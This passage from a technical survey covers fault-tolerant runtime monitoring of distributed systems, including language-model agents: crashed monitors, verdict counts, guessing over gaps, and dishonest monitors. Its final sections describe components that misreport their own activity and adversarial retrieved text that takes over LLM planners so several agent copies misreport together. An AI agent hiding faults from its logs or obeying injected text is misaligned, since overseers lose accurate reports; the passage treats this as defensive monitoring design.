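An orchestrator that collects the logs of several language-model agents is a similar weak point. The software around each agent should therefore number the agent's events and keep them until it receives confirmation that they are in the final log.

### Monitors that crash

Monitors can also fail, and running several helps only if enough of them observe each event. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) proves that if up to t monitors may crash, each event needs at least t + 1 observers. With only t, every monitor that observed the event could crash before passing it on to the others.

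When each event has t + 1 observers, a simple exchange is enough. Each of the n monitors sends the others everything it saw and waits until it has n − t sets of observations, including its own. At most t sets are missing, so the monitor has a set from at least one of the t + 1 observers of each event. Every surviving monitor therefore obtains the complete record and reaches the same verdict.

This exchange depends on knowing t. If any number of monitors may crash, no monitor can safely wait for another. Each must give an opinion based on the records available so far, and the opinions may conflict. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, ask how many different opinions the monitors need so that the right answer can always be determined from the collected opinions.

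Their introductory example is leader election. The election is valid if all agents that have voted name the same agent, and that agent has also voted. Each agent's monitor publishes the agent's vote and then reads all votes published so far.

Suppose each monitor can output only "yes" or "no". In one valid election, A votes for B, and A's monitor outputs "no" because B has not voted yet. B then votes for itself, and B's monitor outputs "yes". In another election, B votes for itself first, and B's monitor outputs "yes". C then votes for itself, and C's monitor outputs "no". This second election is invalid, but the monitors have again produced one "yes" and one "no".

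A third opinion removes the ambiguity:

| Votes a monitor has read | Opinion |
|---|---|
| All for one agent, which has voted | green |
| All for one agent, which has not voted yet | orange |
| For different agents | red |

The election is valid if there is at least one green and no red. The first run gives orange and green, and the second gives green and red. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no scheme with only two opinions works for this requirement.

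The number of opinions a requirement needs is related to how often the right answer can change as more records appear. The election is invalid with only A's vote for B, becomes valid when B's vote for itself is added, and becomes invalid again when C's vote for itself is added. The longest alternating sequence has three steps, so the requirement has alternation number 3. For every k up to the number of monitors, k + 1 opinions are enough for any requirement with alternation number k, and at least one such requirement needs at least k.

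*Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends this result to linear temporal logic. A common version of that logic for monitoring has four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. Even four verdicts are too few for some formulas. *Fault-tolerant Distributed Runtime Monitoring* (Bonakdarpour, 2024) gives an example in which two kinds of request each need an acknowledgement, and two monitors each see part of the state.

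| What happened | Monitor that answers first | Monitor that answers with all the information |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 acknowledged, no request 2 | Has not seen the acknowledgement: presumably violated | Presumably satisfied |
| Request 1 acknowledged, request 2 not | Has not seen request 2: presumably satisfied | Presumably violated |

Both rows contain the same pair of verdicts, but only the first row meets the requirement. Let k now be the largest number of times the answer can change. Bonakdarpour and colleagues show that for every k, some formula needs at least k + 1 verdicts, and that 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 verdicts are always enough. For k = 3, some formulas need at least four verdicts, and no formula needs more than eight.

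The number of verdicts need not be a serious problem in practice. In the election, each monitor could answer "yes" or "no" and report how many votes it had read. The last monitor to publish a vote reads all of them, so the answer based on the most votes is correct. With 1,000 monitors, the answer and the count fit in 11 bits. More importantly, a system should not start its recovery procedure as soon as any monitor reports a violation, because that monitor may simply have answered early.

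These results also simplify the monitored system. Fraigniaud and colleagues let each component produce only one value. Bonakdarpour and colleagues let the system run through many states, but assume that the monitors finish examining each state before the next one begins. Their guarantee for a state applies only if no monitor crashes while the monitors are examining it. Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) study monitors that can crash, and make no timing assumptions. In that setting, the real-time order of events is also difficult to detect.

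### Filling gaps with guesses

A monitor may detect that an event took place but not which event it was, for example because a privacy rule hides a message's content or a sensor fails. It can still give a verdict if the known events determine the answer. Francalanza and colleagues describe work by Basin and colleagues whose monitors can reach verdicts despite missing and reordered messages. This work treats a crashed component as one whose messages are all lost.

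If the known events do not determine the verdict, the monitor can consider what the missing event might have been. *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022) starts from a protocol that assigns a probability to each permitted event. When a gap occurs, each monitor keeps every possibility that its part of the protocol allows, then uses later events to rule some out.

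In one example, one monitor has narrowed a missing event to e1 or e2, and another has narrowed it to e2 or e3. The first monitor then observes e5, which the protocol allows only after e2. It discards e1 and sends the result to the second monitor, which discards e3. Both then treat e2 as the missing event. At the end, each monitor adds up the probabilities of its remaining possibilities to estimate the probability that the system followed the protocol.

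The method assumes that each gap hides exactly one event and that all monitors detect the gap at the same time. Ancona and colleagues call the second assumption a serious limitation because it requires synchronised monitors.

A more basic problem for safety requirements is that the monitors fill each gap only with events that the protocol allows, which assumes the compliance they are supposed to check. Suppose the protocol permits a merge only after a pass, and the monitor observes a gap followed by a merge. It infers that the missing event was a pass. If the event was a failure, this guess hides the violation. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that a violation inside a gap may never be detected. Guessing is useful for working out how far a conversation has progressed, but a verdict that no violation occurred should not depend on it.

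### Components that misreport

Numbering and beacons do not detect a component that misreports its own activity. If the TestRunner finds a fault but never records it, the sequence has no gap and the next beacon's total matches the incomplete record. Kekatos and colleagues note that detecting this requires an independent witness.

Rodríguez and colleagues model a system in which up to t monitors may withhold events they observed, report events that never happened, or send conflicting reports to different monitors. They calculate that each event then needs at least 2t + 1 observers.

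The case t = 1 shows why two observers are too few. Suppose M1 and M2 both observe an event, but M2 is faulty and falsely reports that it did not happen. A third monitor receives one report of the event, from M1. It would receive the same report if the event had not happened and M1 were the faulty monitor, so it cannot tell whether the event happened. With three observers, at least two correct monitors report a real event, while one faulty monitor can produce only one report of an event that did not happen. The monitors can therefore accept an event once t + 1 of them have reported it.

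If up to t monitors may be dishonest, an outside observer collecting their verdicts needs t + 1 matching ones to ensure that at least one comes from an honest monitor. Part of the record is enough to report a violation if that part proves it. For requirements such as agreement on a single leader, reporting "no violation" requires the complete record, because any missing event might break the rule.

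Rodríguez and colleagues cite a security analysis of Chainlink, a network that supplies prices to programs on blockchains. Its members sign their observations, but a leader decides which ones go into the report. According to the analysis, a dishonest leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a detectable trace.

The bound of 2t + 1 assumes that the original events are authentic and that only the monitors misreport them. Only the TestRunner observes a failed test inside it, so adding monitors that read its log would not help if the TestRunner misreports the result. The team would need to run the same tests on three separate machines to tolerate one that misreports.

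Three copies of the same language-model agent may not give independent reports. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* points out that adversarial text in retrieved data can take control of a planner. If all three agents read the same text, all three may misreport, in which case the assumption that at most one is dishonest fails. It is safer not to rely on the agents for reports. Ordinary software can run the tests and sign the results, and a second robot's camera can confirm which sector the first one visited.
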